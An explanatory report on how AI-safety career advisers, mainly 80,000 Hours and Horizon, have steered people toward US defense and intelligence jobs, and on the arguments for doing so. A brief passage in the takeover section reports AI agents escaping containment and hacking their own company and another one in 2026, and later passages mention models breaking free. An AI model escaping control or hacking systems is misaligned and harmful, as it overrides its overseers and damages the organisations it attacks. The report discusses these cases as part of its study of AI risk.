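# Career advice from the AI safety community on defense and national-security jobs

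## Who gives this advice, and which jobs does it cover?

The AI safety community gives career advice to people who want careers making advanced artificial intelligence less dangerous. Since 2017, some of this advice has covered national-security jobs, meaning posts in a defense department, an intelligence agency or a national-security staff, or with a contractor or research center that serves them. The main sources are two nonprofits and a funder. 80,000 Hours, based in London, gives free career advice. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains technical specialists and helps them into policy jobs in Washington. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Most of the advice concerns the United States. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* explains that the federal government will probably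 have more effect on AI through regulation than any other government because it has jurisdiction over the leading AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain.

### Why choose a job by its effect on AI risk

80,000 Hours is named for the length of a working life. It tells readers that this time is their best opportunity to have a positive impact, so they should compare careers by how much good each would do. By that reasoning, a problem deserves more people if it is serious and few already work on it. 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe in 2022, though it believes the number has since grown.

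*The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours' November 2025 guide to American institutions, describes three forms of catastrophe: misuse, conflict between states, and AI takeover.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do great harm, for example when someone makes a biological weapon or a small group seizes a government. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argued in *Will AI take power*, a debate on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the danger of such a seizure is comparable to that of AI systems taking control themselves.

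An AI race could lead to conflict between states. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) describes how the perceived rewards of getting ahead tempt each side to cut safety research, and how even a mistaken belief in a race can intensify the rivalry, as it did with nuclear weapons in the Cold War.

Takeover, or loss of control, means that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington defense think tank, illustrates the root of the problem with a video game. Researchers trained a program on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the right edge, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. A military system with the same flaw might win engagements with no regard for escalation. According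 to 80,000 Hours, a cruder case occurred outside the military in 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked another company and OpenAI itself.

### The advisers and their funder

80,000 Hours has by far the widest audience of the three, with more than a million visitors to its site each year by its own count. It publishes career reviews, which assess the pros, cons and fit of one line of work. It also runs a podcast and a job board, and offers individual advising calls. Around the turn of 2026 it had 50 staff, and its four advisers were aiming for roughly 300 calls a quarter, according to its *Half-year update* for late 2025. The same update reports a survey of 91 organizations, from which staff learned of about 181 new placements that they credit to the job board. That figure covers every kind of job on the board, and it does not show how many of those people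 would have found the same post without it.

80,000 Hours narrowed its focus in April 2025 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work. The organization thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030 and that too few people were working on the risks. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) names nuclear security, outside its overlap with AI, as a field where somebody else might now want to start a careers service. Since then, the organization's new effort on defense work has gone mainly to areas that involve AI.

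Horizon, founded by Remco Zwetsloot, is more directly involved in filling these jobs. Its premise is that government has too few people with AI expertise. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation, notes that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government, where hiring is slow and pay is lower than in industry. The Horizon Fellowship pays people to work full time for one to two years in an agency, a congressional office or a think tank, after ten weeks of part-time training. The announcement *Want to work on US emerging tech policy* asks for an interest in emerging technology but no policy experience, and lists the Defense Department among past placements. A newer program, the Career Accelerator, serves people who are not looking for such a placement. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026)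 mentions mid-career professionals who need support for three to twelve months, as well as academics and experienced policy staff turning to AI.

These notices appear on university career pages. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), for instance, encourages current students to apply, so Horizon recruits well beyond people who already worry about AI catastrophe.

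Horizon also runs Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free website with guides to agencies, fellowships and degrees. Its profiles explain what each institution does, which offices handle AI and how to get in. The narrated editions in Horizon Institute for Public Service's *US Federal Agency Profiles* include the Defense Department (last updated in August 2024), the Office of the Secretary of Defense (October 2024) and the National Security Council (November 2024). All three predate the change of administration in January 2025, and offices and staff in this field change quickly.

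Coefficient Giving reaches people mostly through its funding. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It also funds causes other than AI. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, reports that Coefficient Giving has committed $175 million to it for 2026. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving's current Project Tailwind looks for people to found new organizations.

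80,000 Hours and Horizon are closely tied to each other and to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving is still 80,000 Hours' largest donor, which 80,000 Hours has long disclosed, including on its job board beside Coefficient Giving's own vacancies. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* reports that the organization had received about £45 million by January 2026, more than £20 million of it from Coefficient Giving. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, had given between £1 million and £2 million. Coefficient Giving has also funded Horizon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. 80,000 Hours sends readers to Horizon's website for practical guidance and counts the Horizon Fellowship among the placements it is most pleased to see.

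Critics see a network with an agenda. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* stresses Horizon's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and objects that some fellows worked on policies the movement cares about. Because 80,000 Hours and Horizon share funding, their opinions are not fully independent when both speak well of a job, though the shared funding does not show that anyone dictated the advice.

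### The jobs

The biggest employer is the Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It employs almost three million people, and only a small fraction of them decide anything about AI. Its policy staff in the Pentagon write strategy and rules for the armed forces. One of them was Michael Horowitz, deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities at the time. *DOD increases AI capacity through strategy, alignment* (Clark, 2024) reports his account of how the department was adopting new technology faster.

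The mission of the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is "to accelerate the adoption" of data, analytics and AI across the department, according to its advertisement for a *Policy & Strategy Analyst*. Another vacancy, in CDAO's *Strategy and Policy Directorate*, is for a technical expert who helps write policy on AI safety, security and testing, and who prepares the department's position for White House meetings. Someone worried about AI could find both jobs attractive, even though the office exists to speed up its adoption.

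Test and evaluation means checking whether a military system performs safely and as specified, before and after it goes into service. In August 2026 the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* listed a test and evaluation job for a computer scientist at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, under "AI safety & policy", paying $121,785 to $158,322 a year. The duties include planning tests of AI systems and assessing how robust and secure they are.

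Program managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, choose problems and award contracts to universities and companies to develop technology that does not exist yet. IARPA's TrojAI program, for example, funded methods for finding hidden backdoors in trained AI models.

Intelligence analysts collect and interpret information for senior officials. An analyst might estimate how many advanced chips a rival state has obtained. The American intelligence community consists of 18 agencies and military services, and its AI work includes cybersecurity and the balance of AI power between countries. The National Security Council staff coordinates all these bodies for the president. Julian Gewirtz, later a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, was its senior director for China and Taiwan under President Biden.

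In Congress, the armed services committees oversee military AI, including autonomous weapons, and the intelligence committees follow cyber operations and competition with China. Few bills pass on their own, so a committee staffer who wanted stricter testing of autonomous weapons would probably try to add the requirement to the annual defense authorization act, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass.

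Much of the analysis happens outside government, in federally funded research and development centers, which are independent institutions that agencies fund to do long-term research. RAND runs one, the National Defense Research Institute, which produced *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf et al., 2020). The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the CDAO's predecessor, sponsored the study. Commercial contractors supply staff, software and weapons to the same customers. Engineers at Palantir, for instance, build the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find targets in surveillance data.

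Service members use these systems, and some help build them. The 80,000 Hours review leaves military service off its list of employers, so these jobs matter mostly to readers who have already joined. The Defense Department has tried to create AI jobs for them. According to a report published by the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, the CDAO added about ten data and AI roles to the department's cyber workforce framework. Before that, someone with a talent for AI had to look for a post in finance or general computer science and use the skill there.

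### Getting hired

Many of these jobs require a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. People can't apply for one on their own because an employer has to sponsor them for a post that needs it, as American Public University's *U.S. Government Security Clearances* explains. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, candidates for intelligence agency jobs first receive a conditional offer. Investigators then examine their life history for loyalty, honesty, discretion and conflicting allegiances, and only those who pass receive a final offer. The wait runs from a few months to more than a year, and illegal drug use or worrying foreign ties can make approval harder. 80,000 Hours suggests applying at least nine months before the intended start date.

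Only American citizens, including naturalized ones, can hold a clearance, so many international readers are ineligible for the core jobs. Some congressional offices and the Horizon Fellowship accept green card holders, and many think tanks hire foreigners, but cleared work later still requires citizenship.

Executive branch staff are either political appointees or civil servants. The roughly 4,000 political appointees come in with a president and usually leave with that president. The Senate must confirm the most senior. Appointees set direction and nearly always belong to the president's party, so even an old campaign donation can count against a candidate. Civil servants carry out policy and stay on from one administration to the next. The law requires agencies to hire them on merit, although some analysts argue that recent Trump administration rules bring political vetting into their hiring.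 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because promotion is slow. Fellowships are popular partly because they bypass much of the ordinary hiring process. Congressional staff almost always work for one party and seldom switch.

### Four terms the advisers use

Advisers compare these jobs partly by their *career capital*, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that a job gives for later jobs. An intern in Congress may spend most of the day answering phones and still learn how laws get made and who makes them. A defense job that requires a security clearance can help in the same way. For example, Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with AI agents escaping human control, advertised for a *National Security Expert* who could make its case to people in national security.

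*Influence* is a jobholder's ability to change a decision that affects AI risk. A Pentagon analyst who gets a vague testing rule tightened before the department issues it has influence, even if nobody outside the department hears about it. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they did good more often by stopping accidentally harmful policies than by starting good ones, although 80,000 Hours could not check their stories.

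The *counterfactual effect* of taking a job is the difference between what happens if you take it and what happens if the next candidate does. If the Fort Belvoir laboratory would otherwise hire an equally careful tester, you change very little by taking the post, however much the testing matters.

*Acceleration* means making AI capabilities, or their military use, arrive sooner than they otherwise would. For example, an engineer who gets an existing language model running on a military network a year early has accelerated its military use without making the model more capable.

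## What did advisers recommend between 2017 and 2023?

Between 2017 and 2023, 80,000 Hours gave most of its advice on national-security jobs in general guides to AI policy careers. These guides covered which offices to aim for and which degrees would help readers get in, but had much less advice on what to do once hired.

### Brundage's guide of 2017

80,000 Hours published the earliest of these guides, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage 2017), on June 7, 2017. Miles Brundage wrote it while researching AI policy at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center. The guide separates research, which develops policy ideas, from practice, which puts them into effect. It also separates short-term issues, such as driverless cars, from the long-term issues that far more advanced AI would raise. Its suggestions about defense and intelligence vary by type of work.

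He focused mostly on universities, nonprofits and AI companies for long-term research, because governments seldom came up with new ideas about advanced AI. He was unsure where in government such research would fit best, but gave as examples IARPA, DARPA, the White House science office and the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that studied long-run military competition. He described them as influential in AI and noted that they had already funded or done relevant work. He also mentioned the Office of Naval Research and the homeland security department's research agency, where an employee might affect which projects the government funds.

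In his section on short-term practice, Brundage discussed autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets without a person approving each strike. He thought the National Security Council and the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Pentagon's civilian policy staff, would have an important influence on the rules for these weapons. In the same paragraph he suggested two United Nations disarmament bodies and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban such weapons.

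Brundage could recommend both because he had not reached a position on autonomous weapons. He listed possible benefits, such as greater precision and fewer civilian deaths, and possible harms, such as accidents and a lower bar for entering combat. He also asked whether limits on development would drive the work into secrecy or toward less responsible parties.

For long-term practice, he thought nobody could yet know the best place to work, since nobody knew which policies would need carrying out. He expected years to pass before this work became critical. Until then, he advised readers to build career capital, take steadily more senior posts and switch agencies if the political climate shifted to favor a different one. He also warned that careless talk of strategic advantage could make an arms race more likely.

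Brundage also wanted experts from intelligence and national security to move into AI policy. He thought the field had too few of them, although he considered the security implications of AI a particularly critical area of research. Someone who already worked in policy could start with online courses, a master's degree in machine learning or conferences where AI researchers meet policy people.

He recommended that outsiders seek internships and fellowships, including the AAAS Science and Technology Policy Fellowships, which put scientists into federal agencies for a year. He argued that the most useful knowledge, such as who the key people are and which issues are off the table, rarely gets into books. Nick Beckstead, who funded AI research at Open Philanthropy, answered questions in an appendix. He thought skill at office politics would probably be very important for practitioners and less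 essential for researchers.

80,000 Hours has edited this guide since 2017 and added a 2022 forum post to its reading list, so a few details may be newer than the original. The organization now labels the guide as probably outdated and sends American readers to a later one, which began as an article in 2019.

### The 2019 article

Niel Bowerman wrote that article, "The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy". 80,000 Hours announced it on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and listed the people its staff had consulted, including three senior government officials, three federal science and technology employees, three congressional staffers and several outside advisers to government. The announcement did not say which agencies the officials came from, so it is unclear how much of the advice drew on experience in defense.

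The article's main recommendation covered US AI policy as a whole, not just defense. 80,000 Hours told thoughtful Americans that this work might be one of their highest-impact options, particularly if they could get into a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. It saw room for hundreds of people but warned that any one of them might achieve little. It also hired Bowerman as its in-house specialist on these careers and invited US citizens to get in touch. 80,000 Hours was now recruiting people for the US part of a field that Brundage had described for anyone interested.

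The organization told foreigners that some of the best long-term positions in the United States would not be open to them. A forum reader who asked about similar work in the European Union was told that it would probably be valuable, but that the EU had few of the leading AI companies and that British citizens might do better to focus on British policy.

In paragraphs republished by Giving Compass, a service for charitable donors, Bowerman observed that 80,000 Hours had seen little evidence of governments engaging with more speculative, long-term risks. This helps to explain why the advisers emphasized building expertise. In 2019 they had few existing jobs on catastrophic AI risk to point to, and they were preparing people for decisions they expected governments to face later.

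### After the Project Maven protests

In 2018, Google employees protested their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The protests led people in AI to debate whether military work was ethical, and two interviews on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2019 covered parts of that question.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, brought up the protests unprompted in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, recorded the day OpenAI released its language model GPT-2. He counted them among the most significant recent changes in AI policy because the people building AI had realized they were political agents.

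Clark thought the community talked about militaries mainly to judge them. He wanted it to be ready to make any eventual military use of AI safe, in terms that made sense to militaries. He imagined the United States and China building highly autonomous drone swarms for the South China Sea. If AI researchers had treated the military as an adversary until then, he argued, officers might ignore their safety ideas when those ideas mattered most.

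Clark acknowledged that researchers who talk to militaries may pass on information that is dangerous in itself, and he called it reasonable to hold back for that reason. He also noticed that stigmas were forming about what people in AI could acceptably say on the subject. His argument for conversation and technical advice does not directly support taking a job in the Defense Department, although someone inside could presumably start such conversations more easily.

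In the same episode, Brundage revised one of the ideas behind his 2017 guide. He called the distinction between short-term and long-term issues "super overblown" and said he had helped to spread it, including in an article for 80,000 Hours. He now thought both sets of problems might involve the same actors and even the same policy steps. He had previously classed autonomous weapons policy as short-term work, which he considered less likely to have a high impact, so the change gave readers less reason to treat a job on the Pentagon's policy staff as mere preparation for something more important.

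Helen Toner gave the most direct endorsement of national-security jobs in these years. In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Robert Wiblin asked her whether Americans should simply go and work for government agencies, the intelligence services or the military. "Yeah, I think that's a great idea," she replied. Toner had just helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that studies AI and national security. The hosts disclosed that CSET's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, also supported 80,000 Hours.

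She based this on her experience hiring and managing researchers. CSET noticed a real difference between people who had seen how an agency works and people who had not, and it hoped its research fellows would later take government posts. Toner agreed that almost any government role could be useful experience, even one with little connection to technology. But she advised checking with someone who knew the field, because a first job can make a person look suited to one kind of career and unsuited to another.

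Toner, an Australian still applying for a green card, pointed out that she had not worked in the US government herself. Her endorsement was therefore based on what she had seen of other people's careers.

She expected autonomous weapons to change warfare, but she thought that outsiders and the Defense Department both focused on them too much. She guessed that people looking back in 50 or 100 years would care more about how the department had learned to store data and move it between teams. By that account, someone who wanted to shape military AI should consider working in the offices that run data systems as well as those that write weapons policy.

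Few jobs dealt specifically with AI and security in 2019. Toner suggested learning the basics of machine learning, studying military history and current operations, and perhaps specializing in a neighboring field with more openings, such as cybersecurity. She thought a graduate degree was nearly essential. She also considered summer internships worthwhile, even if the work was attending events and writing notes, because interns met people.

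The interview also exposed a conflict between two pieces of 80,000 Hours' advice. At the time, the organization recommended becoming a China specialist as one of its priority paths, but Toner and Wiblin discussed how time in China and close Chinese friends can make it harder to get a security clearance. Toner believed that people could manage both if they studied in China and then did not keep up close contacts there. That is a real sacrifice for someone who went to learn about the country, and it is much easier to plan for before the trip than afterward.

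### The 2021 career profile

On November 9, 2021, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd posted the organization's profile of AI policy careers, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, on the EA Forum (Todd, 2021). Todd gave examples of "top AI policy jobs to work towards". For people going into the US government, he named the White House science office, the National Security Council, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), DARPA and IARPA. The profile includes a hiring notice from December 2021, so it was updated after he posted it, but its description of CSET as a new think tank suggests that parts are older.

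Brundage had suggested the research agencies as places that might suit long-term work. Four years later, they were on a list of career goals, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense appeared a second time among the recommended organizations, with a link to its vacancies.

The profile mistakenly calls the JAIC the "Joint AI Research Center", which might have led readers to expect a laboratory. But in the summary of its 2018 AI strategy, the Defense Department made the JAIC the focal point for finding uses for AI, piloting them quickly and spreading the successful ones across the department.

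Todd advised people to spend their first few years learning how government works, doing research and meeting others in the field. He told them to hold off on pushing a specific proposal because he thought it was easy to make things worse by accident. His first choice of degree was machine learning, for people who could get into a top-ten computer science school. Otherwise he suggested law at Yale or Harvard, international relations for future researchers, and strategic studies for people who wanted to put policy into practice. He said government posts suited people with US citizenship, patience with slow bureaucracy, and no unconventional past that might cause trouble in a politically sensitive role.

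The job market gave some readers another reason to consider government. Todd explained that, until shortly before, it was hard for a researcher to enter the field without quickly becoming one of its top 30 or so people. Research posts were still scarce in 2021, but policy positions could absorb hundreds of people. He advised readers who could not find a research post to either keep building expertise until the field grew or concentrate on policy positions. For an American with a security studies degree, a policy position could easily mean a job at the Defense Department.

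### The 2023 revision

Public interest in governing AI grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*. In July 2023 the organization revised the 2019 article and renamed it "Working in US AI policy". The revision added "potentially catastrophic risks" to long-term effects as a reason to pursue US policy careers, and dropped Bowerman's remark that governments paid little attention to such risks. In 2019, 80,000 Hours had described the best American positions as closed to foreigners, but it now said they might be much harder for foreigners to get.

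In the revision, 80,000 Hours prioritized three groups of issues after talking to experts. One was international cooperation on AI. Another was policies that affect races between countries, such as controls on foreign investment, visas for AI talent and government research spending. The third was the government's own approach to AI safety, including the use of AI in critical systems, "particularly in the military and intelligence communities". This made military AI a reason to enter government. 80,000 Hours advised readers to choose between these areas by asking where early decisions might set a course for advanced AI that later officials would struggle to change.

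The revised article also has a long list of agencies. In the Defense Department, it names the CDAO, DARPA, the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and the Defense Technology Security Administration, which reviews exports of sensitive technology. In the intelligence community, it names IARPA, the National Security Agency and science adviser posts in the various agencies. Part of the list must have been added after 2019, since the CDAO did not exist until 2022. 80,000 Hours called the list a guess, made after talking to several people who knew Washington and AI, and expected each agency's influence to shift.

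The revision suggests working in Congress for the armed services, intelligence or appropriations committees, among others, or for a lawmaker who has influence on one of them. Its suggestions outside government include RAND, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which all do research for the Defense Department.

80,000 Hours ranked routes into government, though it called the order highly uncertain. It put fellowships that come with a government job near the top, including Horizon's, the AAAS fellowship and TechCongress, which places experienced technology workers in congressional offices. It pointed science and engineering graduates to the Technology and National Security Fellowship, run by a Pentagon innovation office.

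The article judged that one of the best routes for many people was a prestigious master's degree followed by a federal job. It recommended a degree in security studies, public policy or international relations from a top-six policy school; a law degree from Yale, Harvard or a similar school; or a machine learning degree from a top-ten department. It advised against joining the military as a way into AI policy.

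A less obvious route is to work as a systems engineering and technical assistance (SETA) contractor supporting DARPA or IARPA. SETA contractors work for private firms but help an agency's program managers assess proposals and track projects. 80,000 Hours described the job as a common stepping stone to becoming a program manager, who often controls more than $10 million a year in research funding. Few other passages in the guides link a specific junior defense job to a specific senior one.

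The article also allowed for indirect preparation, such as taking a Defense Department job unrelated to AI to gain the experience needed for a later AI role. But 80,000 Hours added that, because interest in AI was growing, it might now be better to start in a job that involved AI or other emerging technology. Several people with government experience recommended finding an official who was rising quickly, working closely with that person and becoming indispensable. Some officials thought this could lead to influence faster than almost any other strategy, especially for someone lucky in their choice of mentor.

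Advisers recommended that applicants for a security clearance keep ten years of records of their foreign travel and home addresses, with the name of someone who could confirm they had lived at each address. Some fellowships required men to have registered at 18 for a possible military draft.

The 2023 article nevertheless ranked a policy job at a leading AI company above a similarly senior job in Washington. It named Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours believed that the companies mattered more to AI development in the near term and had fewer senior staff, so each senior employee probably had more influence. It also thought company employees would learn more about AI, spend less time on unrelated issues, and probably be able to move into government later. The article advised readers who had or could get a computer science PhD from a top-ten department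 to consider technical safety work first. Its advice therefore made national-security jobs a strong option for Americans who lacked an offer from a leading company or had already worked at one.

### What the guides left open about defense

The recommended employers changed little over these six years. The guides of 2017, 2021 and 2023 all mention the National Security Council, the Pentagon's civilian policy staff, DARPA and IARPA. They also recommend getting a graduate degree, building career capital and looking seriously at AI companies. Advisers became more confident about the defense research agencies, which they first presented as tentative examples and later as career goals.

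This continuity may come partly from the people involved. 80,000 Hours thanked Jack Clark, Allan Dafoe, Carrick Flynn, Michael Page and Helen Toner in the acknowledgments of both the 2017 guide and the 2023 revision, while noting that they did not necessarily agree with everything in the texts. Still, when both guides recommend the same agency, that does not count as two independent opinions.

The guides recommended jobs at AI companies more cautiously than jobs at defense employers. Todd's profile recommended DeepMind and OpenAI only for roles in safety, ethics, policy or security, evidently because other work there might make AI more dangerous. It put no such limit on the Office of the Secretary of Defense or the JAIC. The 2023 revision lists the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which develops missile defenses, beside AI safety nonprofits without noting the difference. An engineer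 who compared the entries for AI companies and defense employers could have concluded that any job at a defense employer was acceptable, which the advisers probably did not intend.

The guides also did not explain how to choose between offices with different missions, such as the CDAO and a testing laboratory. The 2023 article called for government standards and evaluations of AI and treated AI in the military as important, but it did not mention the Pentagon's test and evaluation jobs as a way to do that work.

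80,000 Hours' revised 2023 article linked to a longer piece on accidental damage and warned that a careless official can hurt the reputation of effective altruism, mishandle confidential information or worsen a race. These warnings apply to any government job involving AI. The article also told readers to be prepared to work on policies they disagreed with, and occasionally to carry out a superior's plan against their own judgment. It did not say how far to go along with such a plan if it concerned a weapon, or what an employee with a clearance could do about a danger that only classified documents reveal.

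Advisers also had little evidence from experience. The 2019 interviews covered people already in government, most of whom had presumably arrived without 80,000 Hours' help. Todd's two examples of people on the AI policy path were Toner and Ben Garfinkel, then acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both had built their careers in research organizations, and neither had worked for a defense department or an intelligence agency.

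## Why might someone worried about AI risk work in defense or intelligence?

Advisers could point to few people who had taken these jobs because of AI risk, so their case rests mostly on arguments about how governments work. In *Working in US AI policy*, 80,000 Hours expects the typical person who follows this path to have little social impact, but recommends it anyway because a few people might have a very large impact. This is expected-value reasoning, which weights each possible outcome by its probability, so a small chance of a huge effect can outweigh a good chance of a modest one.

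The arguments describe six ways a defense or intelligence job could reduce AI risk. A single job may offer only one or two of them, and each way depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

### Defense spending shapes what AI companies build

Suppose a Pentagon employee helps write the requirements for software that summarizes intelligence reports. She adds a rule that the software must flag any claim it cannot trace to a source, and the department's testers reject products that fail. A company that wants the contract then has a reason to build the feature, and may later find it cheaper to sell the same version to civilian customers than to maintain two.

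80,000 Hours estimates that the federal government spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications in 2024. Ayoub (2026) writes in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, that the Pentagon spends tens of billions of dollars to adopt new technologies.

Government money is more likely to change what companies build if they depend on it. Where the government is the main or only buyer, as with fighter jets, its choices can decide which companies thrive. In a footnote to its 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this influence may be weaker in AI, though it expects federal contracts to matter considerably in military AI, cybersecurity and government cloud services. A start-up that sells only targeting software probably can't turn down a contract whose terms it dislikes, as a company with a large civilian business can.

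Even large technology companies seem to care somewhat about their federal contracts. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that they were pitching ideas to keep those contracts while the White House worked with AI companies on safety measures. Those measures were secret, so outsiders cannot easily check what the companies went on to build.

Someone working in government may also be able to influence what it requires of the AI companies it buys from. In a memo on January 9, 2026, the secretary of defense ordered the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, quotes the memo's requirement that the military be able to replace system components "at commercial velocity". A department that can quickly swap one company's model for another's has more bargaining power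 with every supplier. Officials could use that power to insist on better testing, or to drop a supplier that wants limits on how the military uses its model. A junior employee who hopes for better testing has to convince superiors who have been ordered to move fast. 80,000 Hours nonetheless lists this argument first among the advantages in its 2026 career review of national-security work.

### Officials rely on the specialists near them

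Elected officials cover so many subjects that they depend on specialists in government. 80,000 Hours argues that these specialists carry out decisions and also heavily inform officials' priorities and goals. A senior official with half an hour to decide on an AI system will probably read a short memo, and its writer chooses which options and risks to include. Several people told 80,000 Hours about colleagues with science backgrounds who ended up responsible for issues well outside their training because everyone assumed they knew the most about anything technical.

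Jack Clark described the same gap from outside government in his 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours. He spent perhaps half his time explaining AI to policymakers, and found that they were used to thinking four or five years ahead but rarely heard a coherent technical account of where AI might go in that time.

The government does seem to have lacked expertise. Speakers lamented this at every national security and technology conference that 80,000 Hours had attended by 2023. But 80,000 Hours thought much of the demand was probably for machine learning engineers and other technical specialists, and an engineer the department hires to build a system may have no say in whether to use it. Officials can also get expertise elsewhere. The White House staff whom Tucker wrote about in August 2026 were working out safety measures with the AI companies. An independent expert inside government would be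 a useful check on what the companies tell officials, but would have to compete with them for attention.

The larger doubt is whether concern about AI safety makes someone a better adviser. 80,000 Hours says it does not know how much a typical talented official's decisions would improve with more concern for the long-term effects of AI. If the improvement is small, a safety-minded adviser would achieve little more than whoever would otherwise have held the job, even if the secretary of defense consulted them every week.

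### Staff can stop bad policies

Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they did good mostly by blocking accidental harm, though they also described starting programs worth tens of millions of dollars, saving Americans hundreds of millions, or moving billions to a better use. 80,000 Hours gives more weight to blocking harm as a model for AI work, since it lets someone be useful without ever getting a bold proposal adopted.

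Suppose an office circulates a draft rule that lets units install an updated AI model without retesting it, because the author assumes that updates are minor. A reviewer who knows that further training can change how a model behaves explains the problem, and the author adds a retesting requirement. The reviewer could do this with some technical knowledge and a place on the distribution list, without any authority over the author.

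A reviewer who is worried about AI risk can get technical mistakes fixed because military leaders also want the system to be reliable. The reviewer has much less influence when leaders intend the result. The order to build an AI-first military was deliberate, so no reviewer could have presented it as an oversight. The argument for taking these jobs is therefore strongest for technical mistakes and weakest for the questions that many people in AI safety care about most, such as how fast to deploy a system and whether to deploy it at all.

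The interviews are also a biased sample, because 80,000 Hours reports the answers of mid-level and senior employees, who had stayed long enough to be promoted. People who left the government after trying and failing to stop something would have told different stories.

### The state can defend against misuse by others

AI companies can refuse to serve a customer who seems to be planning an attack, but they lack the US government's powers to arrest people, intercept foreign communications and negotiate with other countries. 80,000 Hours therefore considers the government one of the best places to work on stopping misuse. Its 2026 video on AI in China describes smugglers who get American chips into China, Chinese companies that copy American models on an industrial scale, and poor security around the most valuable technical secrets. 80,000 Hours believes the United States could deal with these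 gaps using powers it already has. For example, an intelligence analyst can trace a smuggling route so that the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports, can act against it.

Defense also gets most of the money. According to 80,000 Hours, the federal center that would probably house any future AI regulation runs on about $15 million a year. The $11 billion for autonomous military applications in 2024 was more than 700 times as much. One person might still do more good at the federal center, since a capable newcomer is a much larger addition to a small organization than to the Pentagon.

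This argument supports taking a job only if defenders lack something the new employee can supply. What they lack may be access to the most capable models. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) praised a June 5 presidential memorandum that committed the government to using the most capable AI. As the title indicates, he thought the next step was to let defenders use it. If access is the bottleneck, an employee who speeds up approvals might help more than one who knows a great deal about AI risk.

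The argument also assumes that the government will be the defender, but an agency that learns how to stop an AI-assisted cyberattack also learns much of what it needs to launch one.

### People must be in place before a policy window opens

Political scientists and advisers call a short period in which major change becomes possible a *policy window*. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and which greatly expanded government surveillance. Officials in a crisis have no time to train experts, so they turn to people they already trust. When COVID-19 arrived, specialists who had worked on biosecurity for years very quickly became advisers on major decisions.

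An AI crisis could be an accident or an attack. After the November 2026 elections, Rob Wiblin argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that meaningfully slowing the AI race would probably take another warning at least as shocking as that year's Hugging Face hacks. The government's response would depend on which proposals people had already worked out. For example, Tom Milton, whose company builds tools for checking how AI chips are used, said on the podcast that if the United States and China agreed to pause the training of advanced AI next month, the only way to verify it would be to shut data centers down entirely, because better tools are not ready. He estimated that about 50 engineers worldwide work on such tools.

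Defense and intelligence staff are arguably closer than most people to the decisions a government makes in a crisis. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy imposed a naval quarantine and negotiated with the Soviet leader without convening Congress to debate the response. But few people take part in decisions like that, and most Pentagon employees learn of them from the news.

80,000 Hours warns that newcomers would have to predict which agency will win the disputes over who handles AI, and then get a job there well in advance. As a hedge, it suggests becoming someone whose advice officials seek wherever the decision is made. That takes years, and there may not be many left before AI systems can do AI research on their own. According to 80,000 Hours, many technical staff at AI companies, including Clark, who went on to co-found Anthropic, now think AI systems could take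 over AI research entirely in 2028 or 2029, or even as early as 2027. Someone who applies for a cleared job in December 2026 might not start until 2028.

80,000 Hours says people overestimate how long they need to become useful in AI policy more often than they underestimate it. For anyone who expects the main decisions to be made within three to five years, it recommends fellowships, jobs in Congress or short master's degrees over a doctorate.

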